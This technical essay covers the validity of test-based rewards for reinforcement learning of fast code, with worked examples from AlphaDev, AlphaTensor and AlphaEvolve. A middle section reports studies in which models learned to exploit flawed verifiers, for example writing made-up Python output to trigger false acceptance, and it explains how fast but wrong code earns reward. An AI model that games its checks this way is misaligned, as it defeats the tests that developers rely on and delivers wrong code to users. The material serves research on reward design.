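# Validity of reward signals for learned code when exhaustive testing is infeasible

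## What does it mean for a reward for correct, fast code to be valid?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When the system writes computer programs, the reward usually comes from running them on a set of test inputs. A program scores well if it gives the right answers and scores nothing if it crashes or gives wrong ones. Developers can also include running time in the score, hoping the system will learn to write code that is fast as well as correct.

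The system in training is the learner, and each program it proposes is a candidate. The learner may be a search agent, such as the one that Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, describe, which builds a sorting routine one machine instruction at a time. More often now it is a language model. For that case Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the training loop in four steps. The model writes a group of candidates for one programming problem, say eight. A harness, which is the code that runs candidates and checks and times them, gives each a reward. The training code then works out how each candidate did relative to its group:

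advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Finally, it adjusts the model to make candidates with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of the eight candidates get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first two have an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

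This loop reinforces programs regardless of why they scored well, so an incorrect program whose errors the tests miss is reinforced as strongly as a correct program with the same score.

### The intended reward and the observed reward

Suppose there is already a slow program that does the job, the reference implementation, and the learner has to match its behaviour in less time. The speedup of a candidate is the reference's running time divided by the candidate's, so a speedup of 2 means half the time. What the developer wants to pay for is this:

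intended reward = speedup, if the candidate gives the right result on every allowed input; otherwise 0

Usually nobody can compute that, because there are too many allowed inputs. The harness computes something else:

observed reward = measured speedup, if the verifier accepts the candidate; otherwise 0

The verifier is whatever decides whether a candidate is correct, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Both formulas describe a gated reward, which gives credit for speed only if the verifier accepts the candidate. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast solutions to competition problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, they warn that giving speed credit to fast but wrong code can corrupt the training signal.

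The observed reward is valid to the extent that it ranks candidates in the same order as the intended reward. The order matters more than the size of the rewards. Doubling every speedup would leave all the advantages unchanged, but a harness that scored a wrong program above a correct one would train the model towards the wrong one.

The words "to the extent" are needed because almost no reward would pass a strict yes-or-no test. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives such a test, calling a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two ways of behaving in opposite orders. Almost every pair is hackable in this sense, because a learner's score is an average over the programs it might write, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose there is one wrong program and two right ones with true speedups of 1 and 3, so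 that the intended rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the harness observes 0, 2 and 3. Both rewards rank the programs in the same order. A learner that always writes the middle program has an intended average of 1 and an observed average of 2, while a learner that writes the best program half the time and the wrong one half the time averages 1.5 on both. The second learner therefore scores higher on the intended reward but lower on the observed one.

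Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such mixtures are included, two reward functions avoid every reversal only if they rank all learners identically or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive. That seems right for timed code, because every clock has some error and so every timed reward would fail. It is more useful to ask which candidates a reward ranks in the wrong order, and whether the learner is likely to write them.

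### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a candidate that is wrong, and a false rejection when it fails a candidate that is right. A sound verifier never makes a false acceptance if its stated assumptions hold.

A verifier that rejects every program is sound but worthless as a reward. A better one might search for a proof of correctness for ten seconds and reject any program it has not proved correct by then. It would reject some correct programs but accept no incorrect ones. Finite test suites tend to make the opposite error. If the expected outputs are right, a suite should pass every correct program, but it also passes any incorrect program that fails only on untested inputs.

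### The midpoint of two integers

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the element halfway between two positions, *lo* and *hi*. Both positions are 32-bit integers from 0 to 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. A program can compute the midpoint as (lo+hi)/2 or as lo+(hi−lo)/2, which needs an extra subtraction.

The two formulas are mathematically equal, but with signed 32-bit integers the first fails when the sum reaches 2³¹, because the sum no longer fits. In Java the sum wraps round to a negative number, so for 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 the first formula returns −397,483,648 instead of 1,750,000,000.

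People have made this mistake in real code. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) recounts that the binary search Bloch wrote for Java's standard library contained the first formula for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. The error appears only on arrays of roughly a billion elements or more. Jon Bentley had printed the equivalent line in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, after he had both proved the program correct and tested it.

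Suppose a learner proposes (lo+hi)/2, which runs 1.2 times as fast as the reference, the subtraction formula. Its intended reward is 0, because it is wrong on some allowed inputs, and the reference's is 1. Whether the observed rewards match this order depends on how the test inputs are chosen. If the tests come from arrays of up to a million elements, the sum never exceeds two million, so (lo+hi)/2 passes every test, however many there are. It then receives an observed reward of 1.2, more than the reference's 1. If each test instead draws both positions uniformly from the full range, the sum overflows in just under half of all cases. A set of ten such tests misses the error about one time in a thousand. Otherwise, the observed rewards are 0 for (lo+hi)/2 and 1 for the reference, as intended.

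Bloch gives another repair, which adds the two numbers and then halves the sum as an unsigned quantity. He thinks it is probably faster than the subtraction, so a program that is both correct and fast exists. But a learner that already receives a reward of 1.2 for the wrong formula has little incentive to find it.

### Why false acceptances matter more once a learner searches

Suppose one candidate in a thousand is wrong, passes the verifier, and runs faster than every correct program. Someone who checks a single candidate will almost certainly not encounter such a program. With the same verifier, a search that generates a thousand candidates and keeps the best-scoring one returns a wrong program with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten thousand candidates, the search is almost certain to return a wrong program.

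Random errors do less harm during training. Rad and colleagues define J as 1 minus a verifier's false-acceptance rate minus its false-rejection rate. In their mathematical model, the learner improves when J is above zero, drifts at zero and deteriorates below it. As long as J is above zero, errors mainly change the speed of learning. In their code experiments, however, false acceptances did slightly more harm than false rejections. At J = 0.3, a learner scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with no added errors, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026). *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also flips test results at random, and Gupta and Joshi report that flips of up to 15% applied to whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points. The "error-free"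 baseline in those experiments is itself a test suite, though, and the paper acknowledges that a finite suite does not establish correctness on every input.

A test suite makes systematic errors. It accepts the same wrong program every time, and a learner can come to rely on that. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such errors into a verifier and used it to train small models on sums of decimal numbers. When the verifier rejected right answers written in a certain format, the models dropped the format and ended up about as accurate as with a clean verifier. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", progress stalled. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models started writing Python-like code with made-up output, and their accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. A learner can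 avoid false rejections as long as the verifier still accepts some right answers, but false acceptances reward it for continuing to give wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude in their survey that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the learner can find the error and reproduce it.

The most careful evidence on the other side comes from a preregistered analysis in Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained a small language model twice on the same short Python exercises, once with their original tests (about three per exercise) and once with about a hundred generated tests per exercise. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two versions of the model finished within 0.2 points of each other on held-out exercises, and false acceptances did not become more common during training. On inspection, 47.57%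 of the false acceptances were real bugs, and the rest were not clearly wrong. So a model can be rewarded for wrong programs without producing them more often, at least over 400 training steps.

That result is important, but it is weaker evidence about timed rewards, because in Zhang's experiment an accepted wrong program earned exactly what an accepted right one did. Once speed counts, a program that leaves out part of the work can earn more than the programs that do all of it, as the midpoint example shows, and training can then favour it. This does happen in practice. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) that one optimisation harness had accepted.

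### Why no verifier settles every case

Testing every input would solve the problem, but it takes too long even for the midpoint, which has 2⁶² pairs of positions. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 146 years. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, did the same calculation for a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers and got more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

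Dijkstra's claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing them all does prove it correct. Dijkstra's own example concerns how long exhaustive testing would take, not whether it is logically possible. His remedy was to argue from the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

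Arguing from structure also has a limit, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. Giving the right result on every allowed input is one of these properties, so no single verifier can always be right about whatever a learner might write. Every verifier leaves some programs undecided, gets some wrong, or handles only a limited class of programs. The midpoint formulas belong to a manageable class, since each is a few arithmetic steps on two numbers of fixed size, and the theorem does not prevent a verifier from deciding whether they are correct.

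### The specification, the check and the clock

Besides the correctness check, an observed reward can go wrong through the speed measurement or the specification, which states what a correct program must do on every allowed input. Ye and colleagues keep all three separate. The existing program serves as the specification, a machine-checked proof establishes that the replacement is equal to it, and a separate workload measures the speed.

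Suppose the reference implementation had used Java's old line, (lo+hi)/2. A perfect equivalence check would then reject the repaired version, lo+(hi−lo)/2, because the two disagree wherever the sum overflows. The repaired program would receive no reward, and the fault would be in the specification, not the check. Now suppose instead that the specification limited arrays to a billion elements. Then (lo+hi)/2 would be right on every allowed input, and the tests on small arrays would have ranked the two formulas correctly. The definition of soundness mentions stated assumptions because of cases like Bentley's proof, whose claim that the line computes the average holds for mathematical integers but fails for machine integers when the sum overflows.

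Speed measurements can be unreliable even when every candidate program is correct. Chambon and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which identical code appeared to run 1.91 times as fast as itself. When they reran unchanged programs on the machines that were doing the training, a program's rank against a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. The two midpoint formulas differ by only one subtraction, so with timing this noisy, either could be measured as faster.

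## When can a learned program be tested on every input?

Three 32-bit integers can take 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, so testing a three-number sorting routine on all of them would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion runs a second. But if the routine only compares and copies numbers, 13 runs are enough to prove it correct on every one of those inputs. DeepMind's researchers used this fact in the reward for sorting code written by their search agent, AlphaDev. For some of AlphaDev's other tasks, they had to rely on tests that could not prove the code correct on every input.

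### The assembly game

Large sorting functions split a long list into short pieces and call a small routine on each piece, so routines that sort three, four or five numbers run extremely often. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned the search for better ones into a single-player game. The player writes a program in assembly language, the readable form of a processor's own instructions. It starts with an empty program, and each turn adds one instruction. For sorts of a fixed length, three kinds of instruction are available:

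- a *move* copies a value from one place to another, where a place is a memory location or a register (one of the processor's few internal storage slots);
- a *compare* records whether one value is less than, equal to or greater than another;
- a *conditional move* copies a value only if the latest comparison had a certain result, such as "less" or "greater or equal".

After every turn, the harness runs the unfinished program on a complete set of test sequences and compares each output with the correctly sorted sequence. The reward combines this result with a measure of speed, which for these routines was the program's length. Programs earn partial credit for correctness. Mankowitz told The Next Web (2023) that the team rewarded AlphaDev for sorting more and more of the sequences. A pass-or-fail reward would have given no credit for partial progress on an unfinished program.

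AlphaDev found a 17-instruction routine for three numbers, where the best human version had 18, and a 42-instruction routine for five, where the best human version had 46. For four numbers it matched the human record of 28. One of its 17-instruction routines sorts the numbers a, b and c with three comparisons:

1. It compares b and c, and keeps the smaller as m and the larger as M.
2. It compares M and a. The larger is the last number of the output, and the smaller is a provisional middle number.
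3. It compares a and m. If a is no larger than m, the output starts with a and then m. Otherwise it starts with m, followed by the provisional middle number.

The standard routine takes the smallest of all three numbers at the end. AlphaDev's takes only the smaller of a and m, which saves an instruction, because step 1 has already ensured that m is no larger than M. Mankowitz and Michi remark that the omission looks like a mistake. A human reviewer might well hesitate over it, but a complete test shows whether the routine is correct.

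Mankowitz and colleagues also searched exhaustively through roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days, and proved that no program with fewer than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. They could not do the same for four or more numbers.

### Why 13 tests are enough for three numbers

The inputs (5, 5, 90) and (1, 1, 2) contain different numbers, but in both cases the first two are equal and the third is larger. If a program can only copy and compare values, its first comparison has the same result on both inputs. Any conditional move that follows happens in both runs or in neither, so the next comparison also involves values from the same positions. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two outputs take their numbers from the same input positions in the same order. If the program sorts (1, 1, 2), it also sorts (5, 5, 90) and every other triple with that pattern.

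So the harness only has to try one example of each pattern of order and ties. For three numbers there are 13:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| All different | 123, 132, 213, 231, 312, 321 |
| Two equal, the third larger | 112, 121, 211 |
| Two equal, the third smaller | 122, 212, 221 |
| All equal | 111 |

The argument depends on which instructions the harness allows. A program that could compare its inputs with a constant might sort every triple except those containing 1,234,567 and still pass all 13 tests. Addition breaks the argument too, because the midpoint formula (lo+hi)/2 is right for small numbers but overflows for large ones in the same order. A program also must not read a register before storing something in it, because its result could then depend on a leftover value. AlphaDev's rules forbid such reads.

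Testing only the six orders in which all three numbers differ is not enough, because a program can sort all six correctly and still fail when two numbers are equal. Ullrich and Hack (2024) test only these orders in a draft of *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, which searches for the same kind of routine without reinforcement learning. They argue, incorrectly, that a program without constants that sorts every permutation of 1 to n must sort every input. Suppose a routine copies c into a spare register s and then compares a and b. If a is smaller, it copies a into s. If b is smaller, it copies b into s and a into b's place. It then copies s into a's place and correctly sorts the three places. If a and b are equal, s still holds c, so the routine overwrites a with c before the final sort.

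If a and b differ, this correctly puts the smaller one first. If they are equal, neither conditional copy into s happens, so s still holds c, and the routine overwrites a with c. Given (1, 1, 2), it returns (1, 2, 2). The routine passes all six permutations but fails on 112 and 221.

The three-number routine that Ullrich and Hack print in full handles all 13 cases, so the gap is in their argument, not in that program. The gap also doesn't affect one of their main results, a search of every 19-instruction program for sorting four numbers that found none that sorts all 24 permutations. (They start counting once the numbers are in registers, so their minimum of 20 corresponds to AlphaDev's 28.) Testing only permutations can cause false acceptances but not false rejections, and this search accepted no programs.

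### How the number of cases grows

For N numbers, the count of patterns is the ordered Bell number. To calculate it, let S(N, k) be the number of ways to divide N positions into k groups, where the numbers in each group are equal. There are k! ways to put the groups in order, so

number of cases = 1! × S(N, 1) + 2! × S(N, 2) + … + N! × S(N, N)

For three numbers this gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 13. The count rises to 75 for four numbers, 541 for five, 4,683 for six, 47,293 for seven and 545,835 for eight.

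A modern processor can run a short program 4,683 times in well under a second, but AlphaDev repeated the test after every instruction of every game. It also fed the contents of memory and registers after the test runs into its neural network, so more test sequences meant more computation for the network. Mankowitz and colleagues report that training slowed considerably at six numbers and considered larger sizes intractable with this method. Ullrich and Hack also found checking every input impractical from about six numbers on, even though they tested only 720 permutations at that size.

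### The zero-one principle

An older theorem, the zero-one principle, allows a much smaller test set for sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two particular places and puts the smaller one in the first place and the larger one in the second. If a network correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every sequence of numbers. For eight numbers, that means 2⁸ = 256 tests instead of 545,835.

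If a network fails to sort some list of numbers, the proof constructs a list of zeros and ones that it also fails to sort. For example, suppose a faulty network receives (4, 3, 2, 1) and returns (1, 3, 2, 4), with the 3 wrongly ahead of the 2. Replace every number that is at least 3 with a 1 and every smaller number with a 0, so the input becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so taking the smaller or larger of two numbers and then replacing it gives the same result as replacing both numbers first. Each compare-and-swap therefore outputs the replaced versions of its original outputs, and the network returns (0, 1, 0, 1), which is out of order.

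AlphaDev's programs are not sorting networks, because a compare and the conditional moves that follow it are separate instructions, and a program can combine them in other ways. Mankowitz and colleagues show that the principle then fails by giving a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 binary sequences of length four but does not sort (4, 3, 2, 1). Tracing the instructions by hand gives the output (2, 2, 3, 4), which is in ascending order but is missing the 1 and repeats the 2.

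The fault is in how the program chooses its first output. Call the inputs a, b, c and d. If c is smaller than the larger of b and d, the program outputs c first. Otherwise it outputs the smallest of a, b and d. With only zeros and ones this always works:

- if c is 0, the right answer is 0. The program either outputs c itself or finds that b and d are also 0, and then the smallest of a, b and d is 0;
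- if c is 1, nothing can be larger than c, so the program outputs the smallest of the other three.

With four different numbers, c can be smaller than b or d without being the smallest. In (4, 3, 2, 1), c is 2 and the larger of b and d is 3, so the program outputs 2. It gets the first number wrong for 10 of the 24 possible orders, yet it would pass every test in a harness that used only binary sequences.

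The proof of the zero-one principle fails when two compared values tie. Replacing the numbers in (4, 3, 2, 1) with zeros and ones, with the cut at 2, gives (1, 1, 1, 0). The program's comparison of 2 with 3 becomes a comparison of 1 with 1, so the result changes from "less" to "equal". This triggers a conditional move that did not happen with the original input. The move copies the 0 into first place, which hides the error.

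### A condition that restores the principle

Replacing numbers with zeros and ones can turn an unequal comparison into a tie but can never reverse it. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the zero-one principle still holds if such ties are harmless. Their condition is that, wherever a tie would change whether a conditional move happens, the value to copy and the value it would overwrite must both lie between the two values most recently compared, or equal one of them. If the replacement makes the two compared values equal, it then makes the other two equal as well, so the move would change nothing. The 26-instruction program violates the condition because, after comparing 2 with 3, it has a conditional move that would copy a 1.

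This alone saves no work, since checking the condition means running the program on all sequences of ordinary numbers. The researchers therefore prove a second theorem, which needs only binary inputs. Whenever a comparison on a binary input is a tie, the value to copy and the value to overwrite in any conditional move that depends on it must both equal the tied value. If this holds for every binary input, the original condition holds for all numbers. The 26-instruction program fails this test on (1, 1, 1, 0), where the comparison ties at 1 but the value to copy is 0.

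AlphaDev can apply the rule while it builds a program by treating any conditional move that breaks it as illegal. Testing on the 2ᴺ binary sequences is then a sound verifier. However, the rule may also exclude correct programs, and the researchers acknowledge that the best program could be among them. The rule does allow the 17-instruction routine described above, in which every tie is harmless.

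The test sets shrank to 64 sequences for six numbers, 128 for seven and 256 for eight, so checking correctness at eight numbers took about as much computation as it previously had at six. A variant of AlphaDev then beat the best human routines by three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight. The researchers changed the neural network and the learning algorithm at the same time, so the smaller test sets were not the only reason for this success.

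### A decoder rewarded on 80 inputs

Sorting by comparison is unusually favourable for exhaustive testing. Mankowitz and colleagues also trained AlphaDev to decode VarInt, a format that stores small integers in fewer bytes than large ones. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, and its top bit indicates whether another byte follows. The number 300 takes two bytes, 10101100 00000010. To decode it, a program drops the top bit of each byte, reverses the order of the seven-bit groups and reads 0000010 0101100, which is 300 in binary.

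AlphaDev's decoder ran roughly three times as fast as the human version on single values. Part of the speedup came from using one addition both to clear a byte's top bit and to record whether that bit had been set. Such arithmetic can treat two inputs differently even when their values are in the same order, so testing each possible order and pattern of ties does not cover every input.

The decoder reads up to five bytes, so a complete test needs all 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, strings of that length. Most of them differ only in bytes after the end of the number, which a correct decoder ignores. Treating those strings as duplicates would leave about 35 billion, but a wrong decoder might let the extra bytes affect its result, and the smaller test could miss that. The researchers instead rewarded the decoder on 80 inputs that covered common uses of the format.

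A decoder that mishandled some rare combination of bits outside the 80 inputs would have earned the full reward. Nothing in the paper suggests that AlphaDev's decoder has this flaw, but the exhaustive tests that the researchers released are for the sorting routines, and success on 80 inputs is weaker evidence than success on every input.

A learned program can sometimes be tested on every input because there are few enough to try. Mankowitz and colleagues generated every possible input and its expected output for Buttons, a programming-competition problem. The order of the inputs played no part in this test. AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions and the human one had 13, but AlphaDev's ran faster because it replaced multiplication with addition and subtraction.

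### The sorting code that people actually run

The sorting routines reached users through LLVM, a compiler project whose C++ library, libc++, includes a standard sorting function. DeepMind's researchers worked out what each assembly program did, rewrote it in C++, and submitted the C++ version. For sorting five numbers, they used a program with 43 instructions, one more than their shortest, because it led to faster C++. A compiler then selects the machine instructions for the C++, and AlphaDev's harness never tested those instructions.

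The exhaustive test therefore applies to the assembly programs, but not automatically to the C++ versions derived from them. LLVM's C++ version also only compares and copies the numbers, so the same 13, 75 and 541 cases would cover it. The record of the change also lists edits to LLVM's own tests for the sorting function.

Such a test should run the whole routine. The C++ code for three numbers first puts the last two in order, then calls a helper function to insert the first. According to a comment in the source, the helper relies on the last two numbers already being in order. Given (3, 2, 1), the helper alone would return (3, 2, 3). The sorting routine never passes it such an input, so a test of the helper on all 13 cases would reject code that works correctly where it is used.

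The library also uses these routines for floating-point numbers, which adds the assumption that comparisons form a consistent order. Floating-point formats include a special value, "not a number", that is neither less than nor greater than anything. A comparison would treat it as tied with both 1 and 2, although 1 is less than 2, and none of the 13 patterns has this form. The C++ specification requires comparisons to form a consistent order. Testing the 13 patterns proves nothing about inputs that break this rule, and according to a comment in LLVM's tests, its sorting function has in the past read memory outside the list on such inputs.

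### Do hash functions need less checking?

Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that AlphaDev could also handle functions that "do not require exhaustive verification of test cases", such as hash functions. A hash function turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that a program uses to decide where to store the data for that key. Two keys collide if they get the same number. The researchers reason that the number of collisions defines how correct a hash function is, so AlphaDev could minimise collisions and running time together.

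An ordinary lookup table can find its data as long as its hash function always gives the same number for the same key. Collisions only slow the table down, so a wrong verdict on the hash function leads to slower lookups but not to wrong answers.

But counting every collision would require testing every possible key, and there are 2¹²⁸ keys of 16 bytes alone, so a harness can only count collisions on a sample. Suppose a learner proposes a hash function that ignores the second half of each 16-byte key, which may well make it faster because it has less to read. On a million random keys, the chance that any two share their first eight bytes is about 3 in 100 million, so the sample would almost certainly not reveal the flaw. But "https://" is eight characters long, so a hash table of 16-byte web addresses that start with it would put every address in the same place. As in the midpoint problem,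 the tests miss an error that makes the program faster.

The claim is weaker still for cryptographic hash functions, which Mankowitz and colleagues also mention. These functions protect passwords and signatures, and they are secure only if nobody can find a collision even by searching for one. A count of accidental collisions in a sample provides very little evidence of that.

DeepMind later applied AlphaDev to hashing. Mankowitz and Michi report a function that was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google released it in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. Their announcement gives no collision figures. The team cannot have tested the function on every key.

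### Testing once and testing every candidate

Most useful functions lack the structure of a sorting routine and have more than a handful of inputs. For these functions, whether a complete test is feasible depends on how often the harness has to run it. AlphaDev explored up to 12 million programs for a task. The table shows how long complete testing would take for one program and for 12 million, at a generous rate of a billion tests a second.

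| Test set | Number of inputs | One program | 12 million programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-number sort, all orders and ties | 541 | 0.5 microseconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Eight-number sort, binary sequences | 256 | 0.3 microseconds | 3 seconds |
| Eight-number sort, all orders and ties | 545,835 | 0.5 milliseconds | 1.8 hours |
| Function of one 32-bit number | 2³² | 4 seconds | 1.6 years |
| VarInt decoder, all five-byte strings | 2⁴⁰ | 18 minutes | 420 years |
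| Function of one 64-bit number | 2⁶⁴ | 585 years | 7 billion years |

For the 32-bit function and the VarInt decoder, a developer could easily test one finished program on every input, but could not do this for every candidate during training. The developer might score candidate decoders on 80 inputs during training, then spend 18 minutes testing the best-scoring decoder on all 2⁴⁰ strings. That final test would keep a wrong decoder from reaching users, but it would not correct the reward. If the 80 inputs missed an error that made decoders faster, the reward would have trained the learner to make that error, and the best-scoring decoder and the closest runners-up might all fail the final test.

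A compromise is to run the complete test only on candidates that are about to earn a reward for measured speed. AlphaDev already limited its timing in a similar way. It measured the speed of fewer than 0.002% of its programs, which is at most 240 out of 12 million, and predicted the speed of the rest. Complete VarInt tests for 240 candidates would take about three days on one machine at the assumed rate, or a few hours on 20 machines. The other candidates would still be tested on only the 80 inputs, but a wrong program among them could not set a measured speed record.

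Even a single complete test is impractical for a function of one 64-bit number, or of two 32-bit numbers, because it would take 29 years even with twenty machines.

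## When can one small check stand in for testing every input?

Two 2×2 matrices of 32-bit integers contain eight numbers, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible pairs, far too many to test. But if a multiplication program has a certain form, checking 64 small equations can prove it correct for every pair. For some other problems, a few random trials can replace a complete test if a known risk of error is acceptable, or a harness can check each answer with little computation as the program produces it.

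### Sixty-four equations

Call the entries of the first matrix a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂, and those of the second b₁₁ to b₂₂. Each entry of their product is a sum of two terms, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, so the usual method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, which Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, writes out in full. Two of its seven products are

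m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Their sum is c₁₂, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. The saving grows with matrix size, because the entries can themselves be matrices. A program can split two large matrices into four blocks each, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and repeat. The work for N×N matrices then grows roughly as N^2.807 instead of N³.

A learner that proposes such a method only has to supply its coefficients. These specify how much of each entry goes into each product and how much of each product goes into each output. There are 16 ways to pair an a with a b, and four outputs, which gives 64 equations of this form:

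sum over all products of (coefficient of the a) × (coefficient of the b) × (coefficient of the product in the output) = 1 if the pair belongs in that output, otherwise 0

For the pair a₁₁b₂₂ and the output c₁₂, m₃ contributes −1 and m₅ contributes 1, which sum to 0 as required. If all 64 equations hold, the method and the definition of matrix multiplication are the same formula, so they agree on all matrices. For 4×4 matrices there are 4,096 equations, which a processor can check in about a millisecond.

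Checking the equations amounts to running the method on 16 pairs of matrices, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. As with the zero-one principle for sorting networks, these tests are enough only because the harness restricts what the learner can submit, in this case to a list of coefficients.

### AlphaTensor's game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned these equations into a game for AlphaTensor, a DeepMind search agent. For 2×2 matrices, the game starts with the 64 numbers on the right-hand sides of the equations. Each move adds one product, and the harness subtracts its contribution to each equation from the corresponding number. When all the numbers reach zero, the moves form a correct method.

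AlphaTensor loses one point for each move, so shorter methods score higher. If it runs out of moves, it loses further points, equal to a number of extra products that would be enough to complete the method. An unfinished method therefore gets the same score as a longer, correct one, and AlphaTensor gains nothing by leaving a method incomplete.

In another experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added a reward for low running time on a particular chip, but gave it to AlphaTensor only after it had found a correct method. This is a gated reward whose verifier never accepts an incorrect formula, though it may not catch other errors.

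Multiplying 4×4 matrices by using Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The specification must therefore include the choice of arithmetic. For example, suppose a learner changed a sign in Strassen's method, so that m₃ became a₁₁(b₁₂ + b₂₂). The sum m₃ + m₅ would then contain an extra 2a₁₁b₂₂. This term is zero modulo 2, so the equations still hold, but with ordinary numbers the answer is wrong.

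### AlphaEvolve and the danger of "nearly equal"

AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping versions that score well. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The program it rewrote was a search for coefficients. The harness scored each version by the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts.

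The search adjusts coefficients gradually, so it ends with numbers such as 0.4998. According to *AlphaEvolve*, the harness rounds every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer when it evaluates a result, so that the method has to be exact. A harness that accepted small errors instead could reward methods with too few multiplications. For example, suppose the task is to compute both a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀. An exact method of this kind needs three multiplications. But for a small number ε,

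((a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁) − a₀b₀) ÷ ε = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + εa₁b₁

This method takes only two multiplications, and the error in the coefficients can be made arbitrarily small. If ε is a billionth, the method would pass any check that tolerated errors of a millionth, and it would score better than every correct method.

### Where the records stand

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48-multiplication method as the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting for 56 years. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, note that a similar result had been announced earlier. Their own version of the method needs no complex numbers and works in any arithmetic where numbers can be halved. Machine integers that wrap round at 2³² do not qualify, because doubling one always gives an even number, so 1 has no half. Strassen's method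 has only whole-number coefficients, so it gives the same result as the usual method even when sums overflow.

For 3×3 matrices, neither AlphaTensor nor AlphaEvolve improved on the 23-multiplication method known since 1976. Tomar (2026) proves in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* that no method with integer coefficients can use fewer, and has checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If fractions are allowed, the minimum is still unknown. Tomar puts it between 19 and 23, and Perminov between 21 and 23. A harness can confirm that a 23-multiplication method is correct by checking 729 equations. It doesn't need to prove that 22 multiplications are too few, which required Tomar to rule out about 75 million sets of possible factors.

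Search without a neural network also does well on these problems. Perminov describes programs that start from a correct method and change it only in ways that keep every equation true, so every method they reach is also correct. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports that one such search found a way to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix with 115 multiplications, a slightly better rate than Strassen's method.

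### Random points for polynomials

Writing out every coefficient is sometimes too slow. The formula (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₂₀ + y₂₀) takes 19 multiplications to evaluate, but multiplied out it has more than a million terms. If a learner proposes another polynomial formula for the same quantity, the harness can give both formulas the same random values and compare the results. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the risk. If the formulas differ, and the harness draws each value independently from a set S, then

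chance that the results agree anyway ≤ d ÷ |S|

where |S| is the size of the set and d is the degree of the difference between the formulas, meaning the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term.

With one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With more variables, let k be the highest power of x₁ that appears. The coefficient of x₁ᵏ is a polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, so by the same argument it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, at most k values of x₁ make the whole polynomial zero, which adds at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|. For the formula above, with d = 20 and about 2³¹ possible values, one trial misses an error with probability at most about 1 in 107 million.

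The bound applies to every wrong polynomial of that degree, whichever inputs it gets wrong. The midpoint tests on small arrays had no such guarantee. But a program with an "if" statement may not compute a polynomial, in which case the bound does not apply. The bound also requires arithmetic in which two nonzero numbers never multiply to zero, such as arithmetic modulo a prime. The harness must draw the values after the learner submits its candidate, or the learner could fit its formula to them.

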